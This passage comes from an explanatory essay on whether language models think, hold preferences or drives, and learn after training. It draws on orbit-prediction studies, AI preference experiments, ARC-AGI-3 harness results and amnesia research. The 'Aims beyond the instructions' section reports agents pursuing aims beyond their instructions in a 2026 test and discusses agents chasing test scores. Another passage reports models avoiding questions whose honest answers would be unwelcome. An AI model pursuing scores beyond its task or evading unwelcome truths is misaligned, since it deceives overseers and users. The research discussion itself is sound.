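Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The law also applies to falling apples and the tides, which an ellipse doesn't describe.

The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system. It learned to predict positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of their variation. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A network that had been relying on Newton's law should have learned this easily, but the transformer predicted the forces poorly.

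They next used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and applied it to the network's forces. It found a different formula for each sample of solar systems. One of them was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which doesn't include distance at all, so a planet would feel the same pull however far it was from the sun. When the researchers fitted a model to the planets' true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same search recovered Newton's law.

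The result was similar in Othello. Networks trained further to output the whole board often got squares wrong, but the boards they produced still had the right set of legal moves. The networks had apparently learned as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the failure with orbits to how the original network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so the network had to learn from scratch that token 3,000 is next to token 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added random noise during training so that it learned to recover from small errors.

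The result then depended on how many earlier positions the network was given. With 100, its internal activity contained the measurements of the ellipse almost exactly but the force only approximately. With two, it was the other way around. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving. But the network with 100 positions made better predictions, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

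A network can predict well without the right causal model. For this network's task, fitting an ellipse worked better than calculating forces. The difference would show if another star passed close to the planet, because the planet would leave its ellipse but still obey Newton's law. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that calculates forces would do better in unfamiliar cases. They relied on probes, so their network may encode the force without using it.

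Unlike these networks, chatbots have been trained on many physics textbooks, and they can state Newton's law and calculate with it. The orbit studies therefore don't show that chatbots lack causal models, but they do undermine the argument that a system that predicts well must have one. Correct answers to everyday "what if" questions don't show that chatbots have causal models either, since people have written so much about dropped glasses and closed bridges that the answers could come from the training text.

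A better test would describe an invented world with an unfamiliar law, for example one in which warm objects attract each other and cold ones don't. Researchers could ask the model what happens when someone heats one object, puts a screen between two others or takes one away. If its answers all fitted the same law, and editing its representation of that law changed them all to match, that would be strong evidence that it had a causal model of that world. If its answers implied one law for heating and another for moving things, it would have failed in the same way as the orbit network.

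Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks developers should train systems to predict the world instead of words. In "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" (2022), he proposed a system that predicts how an action would change a situation, and chooses between actions by comparing the predicted results. It would predict an abstract summary of the situation instead of every detail of a video, to deal with the problem Rothschild raises, that most of the detail is irrelevant.

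Training a system to predict the world instead of words may not be enough, because the orbit network was already predicting the world. Including actions could help more. A network that only observes planets has no data on what happens when something pushes one, while a robot that pushes a cup can learn that the push made it move. LeCun's proposal would gain a lot of support if a system trained this way could predict the effects of unfamiliar actions when language models with access to the same videos could not. If the language models did just as well, there would be less reason to think that training on words holds them back.

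## Whether language models have goals or drives of their own

Newport says that a language model can't want anything. The word "want" covers several things, and a cook might have all of them in one week. By noon she is hungry, which is a bodily drive. She would always rather bake than wash up, which is a stable preference. When her manager tells her to make forty sandwiches, she has a goal taken from an instruction. On her day off she tries a new bread recipe unasked, which is activity that starts without a prompt.

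On the one-type view, language models have no bodily drives and start nothing unprompted. Its defenders can accept that models take goals from instructions, since a chatbot asked for a sonnet aims, in some sense, at fourteen lines. The dispute is mainly about stable preferences. A model could favor the same kind of task whenever it is offered a choice, without ever seeking it out. Such a preference would not be the kind of drive Newport says models lack.

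### Reasons to think they want nothing

A language model computes nothing when nobody is using it. A company can set a timer to run an agent every hour, but then the timer starts the activity. This is a good argument that models don't start activity by themselves, but a weaker argument that they have no lasting wants. A woman in dreamless sleep still wants her daughter to recover from an illness, because she would act on that wish if she woke up. If a model had a lasting aim, its weights could similarly hold it between prompts.

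Hunger depends on a body that has to keep certain quantities within limits. It grows as the body runs short of energy, and eating relieves it. A language model's weights are the same after a week without users as after an hour, and conversation doesn't satisfy any need. Engineers could give a model readings from a robot's battery gauge, but the robot, not the model, would need the power.

The reward used in training serves only to adjust a model's weights. The finished model doesn't receive it in ordinary use, and doesn't necessarily want it. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) warns against confusing the scores that guide training with the model's own values. A child whose parents praise her for washing her hands may come to want praise, or clean hands, or she may just have a habit. Rewards could likewise leave a model with some aim or with none, so researchers have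 to test the finished model to find out.

### Choosing between outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid devastating Earth. They showed a model two outcomes, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the outcomes, because a model with no preference may keep answering "A".

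They then looked for utilities, numbers for how much a model values each outcome, that would explain its choices. In their formula, the probability that it prefers *x* to *y* is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here *μ* is an outcome's average utility, *σ*² is how much that utility varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time when the averages differ by 1, and about 98% of the time when they differ by 2.

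The formula fitted the choices of larger models better. Larger models also rarely made circular choices, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. Random choices among three outcomes would be circular a quarter of the time, but the largest models' choices were circular less than 1% of the time. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the rankings affect more than the choice of a letter, although the models were only describing what they would do.

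Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison of countries but let GPT-4o answer "no preference", and GPT-4o gave that answer for every pair. Without that option, it favored some countries again. The paper also had five models compare job application letters. The models' ratings could change when they had to give reasons, when the scale had a different number of points, or when the prompt described the model as a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

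GPT-4o's neutral answers don't prove that it has no preference, since someone who says she doesn't mind tea or coffee may still take tea nine times out of ten. But if her preference appears only when she has to choose, she is unlikely to go out looking for tea. The experiment with the neutral option tested only how GPT-4o values lives in different countries, so its other rankings may be more robust. Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o's rankings stayed much the same across seven languages and various changes of wording, though in those tests the model still had to choose.

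### Doing the chosen task

In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models had to do whichever task they chose, so their choices had consequences. In one experiment, they chose between a task and a version twice as long, such as alphabetizing 20 words or 40. Among tasks with answers of similar length, models generally chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, like sorting words or converting temperatures, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. The difference tended to be larger in more capable models.

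In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Nearly all of them most often chose "leisure" questions, written to draw out the kind of text models produce when they can write about anything.

Wang and colleagues argue that training doesn't obviously explain these preferences, because companies reward models for doing tedious work. But they couldn't compare the models with versions from before that training. People complain about alphabetizing far more than about inventing metaphors, so a model could have learned from ordinary text to choose as a person would. The result for leisure questions is even harder to interpret, because the researchers built those questions from what models already tend to write and may have measured the same tendency twice.

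The consistency of the choices also had limits. Some models strongly favored whichever option came in a particular position. Excluding those models weakened the link between capability and consistency for questions and left it unclear for work tasks. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues, which found that models' choices were only moderately consistent.

The researchers came closest to testing unprompted activity when they told the models that they had free time. Of 400 essays, 84% were contemplative, and memory was the most common subject. With a web browser and programming tools, Claude Opus 4.6 tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. These are preferences about how to use a session that someone else has started, so they don't show that a model would start one itself.

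### Preferences that do not motivate

Hunger affects what a person picks from a menu, but it also makes her walk to the restaurant. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences have this second effect. They first used the method of Mazeika and colleagues to rank outcomes for seven models, and the rankings correctly predicted 94% of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If a model's work won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, such as saving 1,000 people from a terminal illness. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised:

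| One version of the prompt | The other version | How often judges preferred work from the first |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Plea to do especially well | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

Offering a model what it preferred made no detectable difference to its work. A plea did improve the models' work, so they had room to do better. The sponsor's promise also had some effect, since the work got worse when the promised outcome was harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so this decline may reflect a learned reluctance that has little to do with the models' rankings.

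There are other explanations for the lack of effect. A model might not believe the sponsor is real, or it might do the same work for any charity, as a conscientious translator would. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most advanced models. But the result shows that a consistent ranking can exist without making a model try harder. Zhou and Ackerman describe a similar pattern in a study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

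### What counts as a desire

Philosophers disagree about what a desire is, so Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, checked language models against two accounts. Interpretationists say that a system has desires if its behavior is complex enough that desires and beliefs explain it best, whatever happens inside the system. Representationalists say that a system has desires only if it has internal states that represent things and play the right part in producing its behavior.

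One objection to the idea that language models have desires on the interpretationist account is that they don't act, because they only produce text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that people now do a great deal through text, and that someone who could act only through text would still have desires. They also cite experiments with games, including the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets any if the other refuses. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had previously played as the one who can refuse. This looks like adjusting a strategy to another player, though it could also be a simple effect of having the earlier game in the context window.

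They consider instability a more serious problem. If a small change in wording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see its actions as pursuing one goal. They suggest two answers. Each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Or all the behavior may serve a single goal, such as pleasing the user.

If each conversation has its own agent, that agent's desires are goals taken from instructions, which the one-type view allows. A lasting goal of pleasing the user would be a better counterexample to that view. Such a goal would explain why models avoid giving unwelcome answers, but it would also explain almost any helpful reply. To test for it, researchers would need cases in which pleasing the user conflicts with what the user and the developer have asked for.

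Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists will find the question easier to settle, because researchers can look inside the models. Mazeika and colleagues have since found that probes can predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and that they predict better in larger models. To show that the model uses this information, researchers would have to alter that information and see whether the model's choices and actions changed to match.

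Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but they find the evidence on whether models have desires inconclusive. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) is more confident about language agents, in which written sentences play the roles of beliefs and desires, and argues that a wide range of philosophical accounts allow such systems to have both. But if the sentence stating the agent's goal came from a user's request, the agent has a desire only in the sense that the cook wants to make forty sandwiches.

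### Aims beyond the instructions

Agents taking a test in July 2026 pursued aims beyond their instructions, according to an August report by the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research (summarized in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). So a language model's goals don't all come from what someone tells it to do. But an agent trained on tasks that a program scores may learn to pursue a high score on any test, whatever the instructions say. That goal would come from training, yet it might affect the agent only when someone gives it a test.

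An aim that came from training could still be a drive, just as people get hunger from evolution and learn to want money. It matters more whether the aim also affects what the agent does when nothing in its task calls for it. Researchers could test this by asking an agent to sort some files and leaving a scored puzzle in a folder it has no reason to open. If the agent kept abandoning the files to work on the puzzle, and did the same during many unrelated jobs, it would have a lasting aim of the kind Newport denies. If it pursued scores only when someone was scoring its work, a goal learned in training would be enough to explain its behavior.

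The technology news site The Decoder reports that METR has urged AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them. An agent's behavior in a single incident can't show whether it came from a drive or a narrower learned goal, because both could lead to the same actions.

### Whether thinking requires wanting

Some philosophers would say that a system that wants nothing can't think either. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker, who defines belief and desire in terms of each other. For him, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. On this account, nothing can have beliefs without desires, so it would be hard to hold that a model understands a situation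 but wants nothing.

However, Stalnaker's definition of desire doesn't require a drive. Suppose a user asks a model to find the fault in a program, and the model does things that would find the fault if it were right about how the program works. That may be enough for a desire in Stalnaker's sense, even though the desire came from the user and ends with the conversation.

Except in a daydream, thinking seems to need direction. Someone looking for a bug has to decide which lines of code matter, notice when a guess has failed and stop when she finds the cause. But the question she is trying to answer can provide that direction. An accountant who doesn't care about her client's taxes is still thinking when she works them out. She may want her fee, but that explains why she took the job, not why her calculation counts as thinking. Some people lose almost all initiative but can still think when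 someone asks them a question.

Wanting to know the answer matters more in a long inquiry. If everyone else would accept a researcher's weak result, her own wish to know may be the only thing that makes her look further. A model may keep checking until it has ruled out every alternative if a user tells it to, but then the user has chosen the question and decided how good the answer has to be.

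## Whether language models learn after training

Newport says a language model doesn't learn while people use it. He is right that its weights stay the same, but the text in its context window changes, and an agent can read notes it wrote weeks earlier.

Experience changes a person's brain, so a woman who has learned a colleague's name doesn't have to look it up before every meeting, whereas an agent that keeps the name in a notes file has to read it again each time. The dispute is over how much a system can learn by keeping notes, and how much it matters if it can't learn some things that way.

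### Learning from the context window

In-context learning is when a model gets better at a task by using material in its context window. Suppose a user makes up the word "sorp" and tells a model that a mug missing its handle and a coat missing a button are sorp, but a complete bicycle and a new pair of scissors aren't. The user then asks about an umbrella without wheels and a chair that has lost a leg. A capable model can work out that the chair is sorp and the umbrella isn't, because umbrellas don't normally have wheels. The same model won't know the word in a new conversation without notes from the first one.

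Developers didn't program this ability. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, describes it as completing patterns. The internet is full of patterns, so a network trained to continue text learns to pick up new ones as it reads. He thinks the network's layers may do this partly by running something like gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training.

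A simple case shows how that could work. A prompt says that 1 goes with 2 and 2 goes with 4, and asks what goes with 3. An ordinary learning program would assume that *y* = *wx*, start with *w* = 0, and change *w* to reduce its squared errors on the examples. One step of gradient descent gives

$$w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$$

where *η* sets the size of the step. If *η* is 0.2, then *w* is 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, and the answer for 3 is 6. But a program can get the same answer without ever storing *w*:

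$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i \,(x_i \cdot x)$$

This compares the new number with each earlier one by multiplying them, then uses the results to weight the earlier answers: 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6. Attention does nearly the same thing if the earlier numbers serve as keys, the new number as the query and the earlier answers as values. (Ordinary attention also converts the comparisons into shares that sum to one.)

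A network with fixed weights can therefore do the equivalent of a training step on the examples in its prompt. Karpathy recalled a paper in which researchers trained a network on points along a line and found similarities to gradient descent in its weights. They also built a network by hand that carried out gradient descent. He stressed that he doesn't know how in-context learning works in general, and the "sorp" example is very different from fitting a straight line. Still, the paper's example shows that a system can learn something from its input while its weights stay the same.

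In-context learning has limits besides forgetting. The window holds only so much text, so during a long job the earliest text can drop out. What a model learned in training can also interfere with learning from the context. When Karpathy was writing a program for building a small chatbot, he wrote his own routine for synchronizing eight processors. The coding models he tried in 2025 kept recommending the standard one, even though they could read his code.

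Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the context window to working memory. A model usually answers questions about a book better if the user pastes in the chapter. Patel estimated that the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 has about 0.07 bits of weights for each token of its training text, but uses about 320 kilobytes of memory for each token in its context window, around 35 million times as much. The ratio exaggerates how much more the model learns from its context, because a single token carries fewer than 20 bits and the network computes the rest from the surrounding text and its weights. But it helps explain why a model can use details in its prompt that it would only partly remember from training.

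### Sutton and Karpathy on what is missing

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in an interview with Patel (*Richard Sutton*, September 2025) that language models learn from the wrong thing: records of what people said and did, whereas animals learn from what happens when they act. Patel objected that a model can predict how a user will reply if someone asks it to. Sutton answered that a different reply wouldn't surprise the model, because the reply would not change it.

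Surprise has an exact meaning in the kind of learning Sutton helped to develop, called temporal difference learning. The system keeps an estimate, *V*, of how well things will turn out from each situation. After each step it calculates

$$\delta = r + V(s') - V(s)$$

where *s* is the old situation, *s′* is the new one and *r* is any reward it received on the way. Suppose a chess program gives itself a 50% chance of winning, takes a bishop, and then puts its chances at 70%. The game isn't over, so it has received no reward, but *δ* is 0.2. The program uses this to raise its estimate for the earlier position and to make the capture more likely next time. It doesn't have to wait for the end of the game to learn that the move was good.

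Sutton also thinks the world is too big for developers to teach a model everything in advance. A new bookkeeper learns that one client always sends invoices late and another hates email, things no training text could have told her. Sutton thinks a system should put such knowledge into its weights as it works.

Patel replied that models already change course within a conversation, for instance when one notices that its approach to a mathematics problem won't work and tries another. Within a single conversation, this is a good answer to Sutton's claim about surprise. If the user says that the broken chair isn't sorp after all, a model can revise its rule and apply the new one to later cases. In a new conversation the next day, the model would start with neither rule, so Sutton's claim holds there.

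Patel also asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and let it learn from experience. Sutton granted that this doesn't have to fail, but said that in the history of AI, researchers who built in human knowledge always lost to those whose systems learned for themselves. His prediction about which method will win doesn't settle what a language model could do if its weights kept changing.

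Karpathy made a more practical version of the complaint a month later. He compared a person's waking day to a context window that fills up, and sleep to a process that moves some of its contents into the brain's weights. Language models have no such process. He suggested that a model might review the day's events, write practice material about them, and train a small set of extra weights for each user.

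Several problems make this difficult. Sutton pointed out that training a network on something new often damages what it knew before. Karpathy added that the practice material a model writes is too uniform. He said that ChatGPT knows about three jokes, and that a model asked ten times for its thoughts on a chapter gives nearly the same answer each time. A model that trains on too much of its own writing gets worse. Models are also too good at memorizing, since they can learn a random string after seeing it once or twice. People can't, and Karpathy thinks this helps them because it forces them to look for general patterns. A model that trained on a day of office email might memorize the wording without learning what the clients wanted.

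Rewarding the model for good results wouldn't solve this either. If a project succeeds, simple reinforcement learning strengthens every step, including the mistakes. A person would normally review the project and decide which parts had gone well. Karpathy thought researchers could overcome all these problems, but that it would take about a decade.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

The ARC-AGI-3 test shows how far a system can get without any change to its weights. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as a set of puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. A player can have up to five keys and an undo button, and in some games can click on a cell. The player is not told the rules or the goal, and has to work out both by trying things and seeing what changes, then reach the goal. Each game opens with an easy level, and later levels combine what the player has learned.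 The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them could finish.

The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here *h* is a human benchmark and *a* is the model's number of actions. A model that needs twice as many actions as the benchmark on a level gets 25% for that level, and one that needs four times as many gets about 6%. The foundation caps the credit for beating the benchmark and gives later levels more weight.

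When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI later found that the testing software, or harness, caused some of its own models' trouble. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away a model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest part of the record when the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol could see a list of recent moves and its brief notes on them, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

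OpenAI then kept the reasoning and used "compaction", which summarizes a long history instead of cutting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%. The company has an interest in this result, and the public games are easier than the private ones. But OpenAI used the same model both times, so the difference came from what the model could still read.

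OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did much better in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its scores on private games under two harnesses and at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
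| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness carries forward only the notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning and compacts the history, as in OpenAI's experiment. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", so much of the advantage probably came from how the adapter handled the history. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on private games, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. It is fairer to compare Sol's score with the 62.7% Astra scored on that harness, and the improvement is still very large.

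With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human benchmark on 96% of levels. It invented its own shorthand for each game. One note recorded the turn, the player's position, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. In a separate test where Astra could run code, it wrote a program that checked its predictions about a maze game against what happened. These seem to be real predictions of what will happen next, which Sutton had said language models don't have, although they were partly in a program.

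The forum post *What LLMs lack* makes the related objection that because a model's weights are frozen, it can't slowly build up a representation of a complex problem unless it has already learned something similar. Astra's shorthand is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. But walls, moving objects and mazes are familiar ideas, and the games may require only new combinations of them.

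Astra may also have been trained on similar games, which could account for some of the improvement between March and September. The foundation believes that developers, intentionally or not, trained earlier models on many puzzles like those in its previous tests. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the right color code for those puzzles although nobody had given it the code. The foundation tried to keep such training from helping by making the private games different from the public ones, but the training may still have helped.

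Even so, ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a system learns, not whether the learning lasts. Most of the games take people only a few minutes. Playing a game doesn't change Astra's weights, so if it played again a week later without its notes, it would be a beginner again. ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

### Whether notes are enough

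For many jobs, a model may do as well by rereading notes as by remembering. An agent that keeps a client's preferences in a file can check them before every task, and the file won't fade as a person's memory does. Patel suggested that models might learn to keep good notes by themselves if developers rewarded them for success over many sessions, just as in-context learning emerged from ordinary training. Karpathy was not convinced, because a model still starts from the same point whenever its context window is empty.

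Notes work less well for skills that people can't put into words. An experienced editor can tell that a sentence doesn't sound like a particular author, but she might not be able to write down how she knows. An agent could instead store a thousand of the author's sentences and read them before each job. That might be enough, but it would be slow and expensive, and would leave less of the context window for everything else. Changing the weights may therefore be needed partly to save time, money and context.

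### Changing the weights during use

Test-time training is one of several ways researchers can change a model's weights after its main training. The model trains briefly on the problem it has to solve. Suppose a puzzle shows three pairs of "before" and "after" grids, and the model has to work out the rule and apply it to a fourth grid. A program hides the "after" grid of one pair and trains the model to produce it from the other two pairs. It does the same with each of the other pairs, and with rotated and recolored copies, so three examples can yield hundreds of exercises. The model then answers the real question with slightly altered weights.

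According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this was the breakthrough technique in a 2024 competition on the foundation's first set of grid puzzles, where the best score was 53.5%. The winning program in 2020 had scored about 20%. On a harder set in 2025, a team from NVIDIA won with 24%, using test-time training and artificial practice puzzles on a fairly small model. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on the harder set was 91.25% in December 2026, though the score alone doesn't show how much changing the weights contributed. The program normally restores the original weights before the next puzzle, so the model loses any improvement it made on the previous one.

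Synapse, a method from Georgia Tech, is meant to make new knowledge last. A second language model writes news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers about an event, and the researchers train the original model on them. They tested the method on invented events set between 2030 and 2035, such as a typhoon in Japan, so that the answers could not be in any model's earlier training data. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that Gemma 3, an open Google model, answered 79% of questions correctly after this training, compared with 54% after a rival method. The updated models were sometimes worse at exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and searching a database worked better for these. The researchers did not test Synapse on a continuous stream of real news.

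The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November 2026 preprint from the University of Illinois and five other universities in which a model edited its own weights directly. The model received its weights and its graded answers to practice math problems, tested possible edits on itself, and then submitted one or withdrew. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But five of eight sessions ended without an edit, three smaller versions of the model either changed nothing or broke themselves, and nobody had independently repeated the result. Every session also started from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on one another.

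Google's "Nested Learning" (2025) tries to prevent new learning from erasing old by letting some parts of a network adjust quickly to the latest text while others change slowly and keep older knowledge. Google reported that a test model called Hope predicted text better than comparable transformers, but Hope was far smaller than the models behind commercial chatbots.

At least one commercial product has come close to learning from use. In September 2025, the company behind the code editor Cursor said it was training its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted the model's suggestions, and releasing new versions several times a day. All users share each version, and the company runs the training, so the model doesn't learn one programmer's habits as a colleague would. As of late 2026, there is no clear evidence that any general chatbot changes its weights in response to each user's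 conversations as they happen.

### What would close the gap

A single improvement that remained after a model's context window and notes were cleared would be enough to refute Newport's claim, but people mean much more than that by learning a job. To test for that, researchers could have an agent keep a real company's books for six months, with new problems every week, alongside a person who started on the same day. They would also check that the agent hadn't lost any of its earlier skills.

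If the agent's weights are fixed, a fresh copy that receives its notes and saved context is just as experienced as the original. People can't pass on their experience so completely. A new bookkeeper who reads her predecessor's files still has a lot to learn. If the agent keeps improving for as long as the person does, its notes are enough for this job, and its fixed weights make little practical difference. If it stops improving after the first week while the person keeps improving for months, it has the shortcoming Sutton describes.

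## How the two claims can both be held

In one blog post, Newport credits language models with an impressive amount of understanding and denies that they plan, want anything or learn. These claims can seem to conflict, because we might expect a model that really understands to do these other things too, and hesitate to say that a model thinks if it does none of them.

Stated exactly, the two claims are:

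1. There is a type of thinking that language models do.
2. There are types of human thinking that language models do not do.

Let *T* stand for "is a type of thinking", *M* for "language models do it" and *H* for "people do it". With ∃ meaning "there is at least one", the claims become

$$\exists x\,(T(x) \wedge M(x)) \qquad\qquad \exists y\,(T(y) \wedge H(y) \wedge \neg M(y))$$

The two claims are consistent because the type of thinking that models do can differ from the type they lack, just as a musician can play the piano but not the violin. To contradict either claim, someone would have to say that models do no type of thinking or that they do every type that people do. People often end up making these stronger claims. For example, someone may conclude that a chatbot doesn't think because it has forgotten yesterday's conversation, or that it has a mind like ours because it solved an olympiad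 problem.

Newport's list includes planning, which is a type of thinking, but also hunger and the ability to remember last week, which aren't. It would be more accurate to say that the models lack parts of human cognition. A system could lack those parts and still think, unless thinking depends on them.

The dispute is over three assumptions behind the one-type view: that thinking comes in types, that one type can exist without the others, and that language models do one of these types of thinking.

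### Whether thinking comes in types

The philosophers Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum write in *Non-Inferential Transitions* that "thinking is not one kind of thing." Their examples include navigating with a mental map, rotating an image in the mind, making moral judgments and doing simple arithmetic.

Some types of thinking differ in ways that psychologists can measure, which suggests that the distinctions between them are more than a way of speaking, unlike the distinction between city driving and country driving. In a 1971 experiment, people judged whether two objects shown at different angles had the same shape, and they took longer when the difference between the angles was greater. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this by the format of mental images. The same part of an image represents both an object's shape and its orientation, so a person has to rotate one image to line up with the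 other before she can compare the shapes. A thought that works like a sentence has separate parts, so she can get from "brown cow" to "cow" without a step like rotation.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum regard inference as a natural kind, a group that psychologists discover rather than just define, because its members share a nature. But they sort thinking by the format of the thoughts and by how one thought leads to another. Their examples don't include understanding language, so they support the idea that thinking has types but not the particular division the one-type view makes.

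Simple arithmetic is on their list, and Claude can do some of it without writing down the steps. By their count, language models may already do several types of thinking, not just one. Both claims could still be true, because neither says that the models do *only* one type.

Different types of thinking can share a condition, just as chess and football are different games that both have rules. Stoljar and Zhang come close to the opposite view, that thinking is a single capacity, when they argue that anything that thinks is rational. But a shared condition such as rationality would count against the view that language models do one type of thinking only if the models failed to meet it.

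A more radical version says that thinking is one ability, which systems have to different degrees, so we should say that language models think somewhat, not that they do one type of thinking. This version fits their uneven abilities badly. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, and a position halfway up a single scale describes neither result. Someone who holds this view could reasonably answer that storing memories isn't thinking, but then a model's poor memory is no evidence that it doesn't think.

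### A man who reasoned but could not remember

We can test whether types of thinking can exist apart by studying people who have lost some of their abilities. People with aphasia retain much of their reasoning despite losing language. Two other conditions impair abilities like those language models are supposed to lack.

In 1953, a surgeon removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from a 27-year-old man known as H.M., who had severe epilepsy. The operation destroyed much of his hippocampus, a structure the brain uses to form new memories. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports tests done 19 months after the operation. H.M. gave the date as March 1953. Half an hour after lunch, he couldn't name anything he had eaten or remember having eaten. But his IQ was 112, up from 104 before surgery, and he showed no impairment in abstract thinking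 or reasoning on a long series of tests.

*Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) describes a test in which H.M. had to sort cards by color, shape or number. The examiner told him only whether each choice was right, and changed the rule without warning. H.M. completed all six stages, so he must have noticed each time that the old rule had stopped working. At the end, he thought he had used the same rule throughout.

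Another patient, K.M., had lost the front part of both frontal lobes. He did badly at sorting because he kept following rules that no longer worked. But when he had to pick out from a group of 25 faces the 12 he had seen 90 seconds earlier, he made only one mistake, whereas H.M. did poorly. Since each man did well where the other failed, a difference in difficulty between the tests can't explain the results. They are good evidence that the two abilities are partly separate.

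The separation isn't perfect. H.M. learned some things after his operation, including new motor skills and the floor plan of his house, whereas a language model with fixed weights and no notes keeps nothing. Memory also seems to be linked to planning. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* reports that when someone asked H.M. in 1992 what he would do the next day, he answered, "whatever is beneficial". *Memory as Social Glue* describes K.C., who after a motorcycle accident could neither relive events from his own life nor imagine new ones, though his general intellect, language and working memory were intact.

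Researchers have also become more cautious about which abilities H.M. kept. *Dynamic Hippocampal and Prefrontal Contributions to Memory Processes and Representations* says that the other abilities of patients like him "initially seemed to remain intact", and *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* argues that he had some problems with language too.

### People who think when someone asks

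*Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three people with damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to start actions. They did almost nothing unless someone prompted them, though their intellectual abilities were normal. *Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) adds that such patients typically say their minds feel empty when nobody is prompting them.

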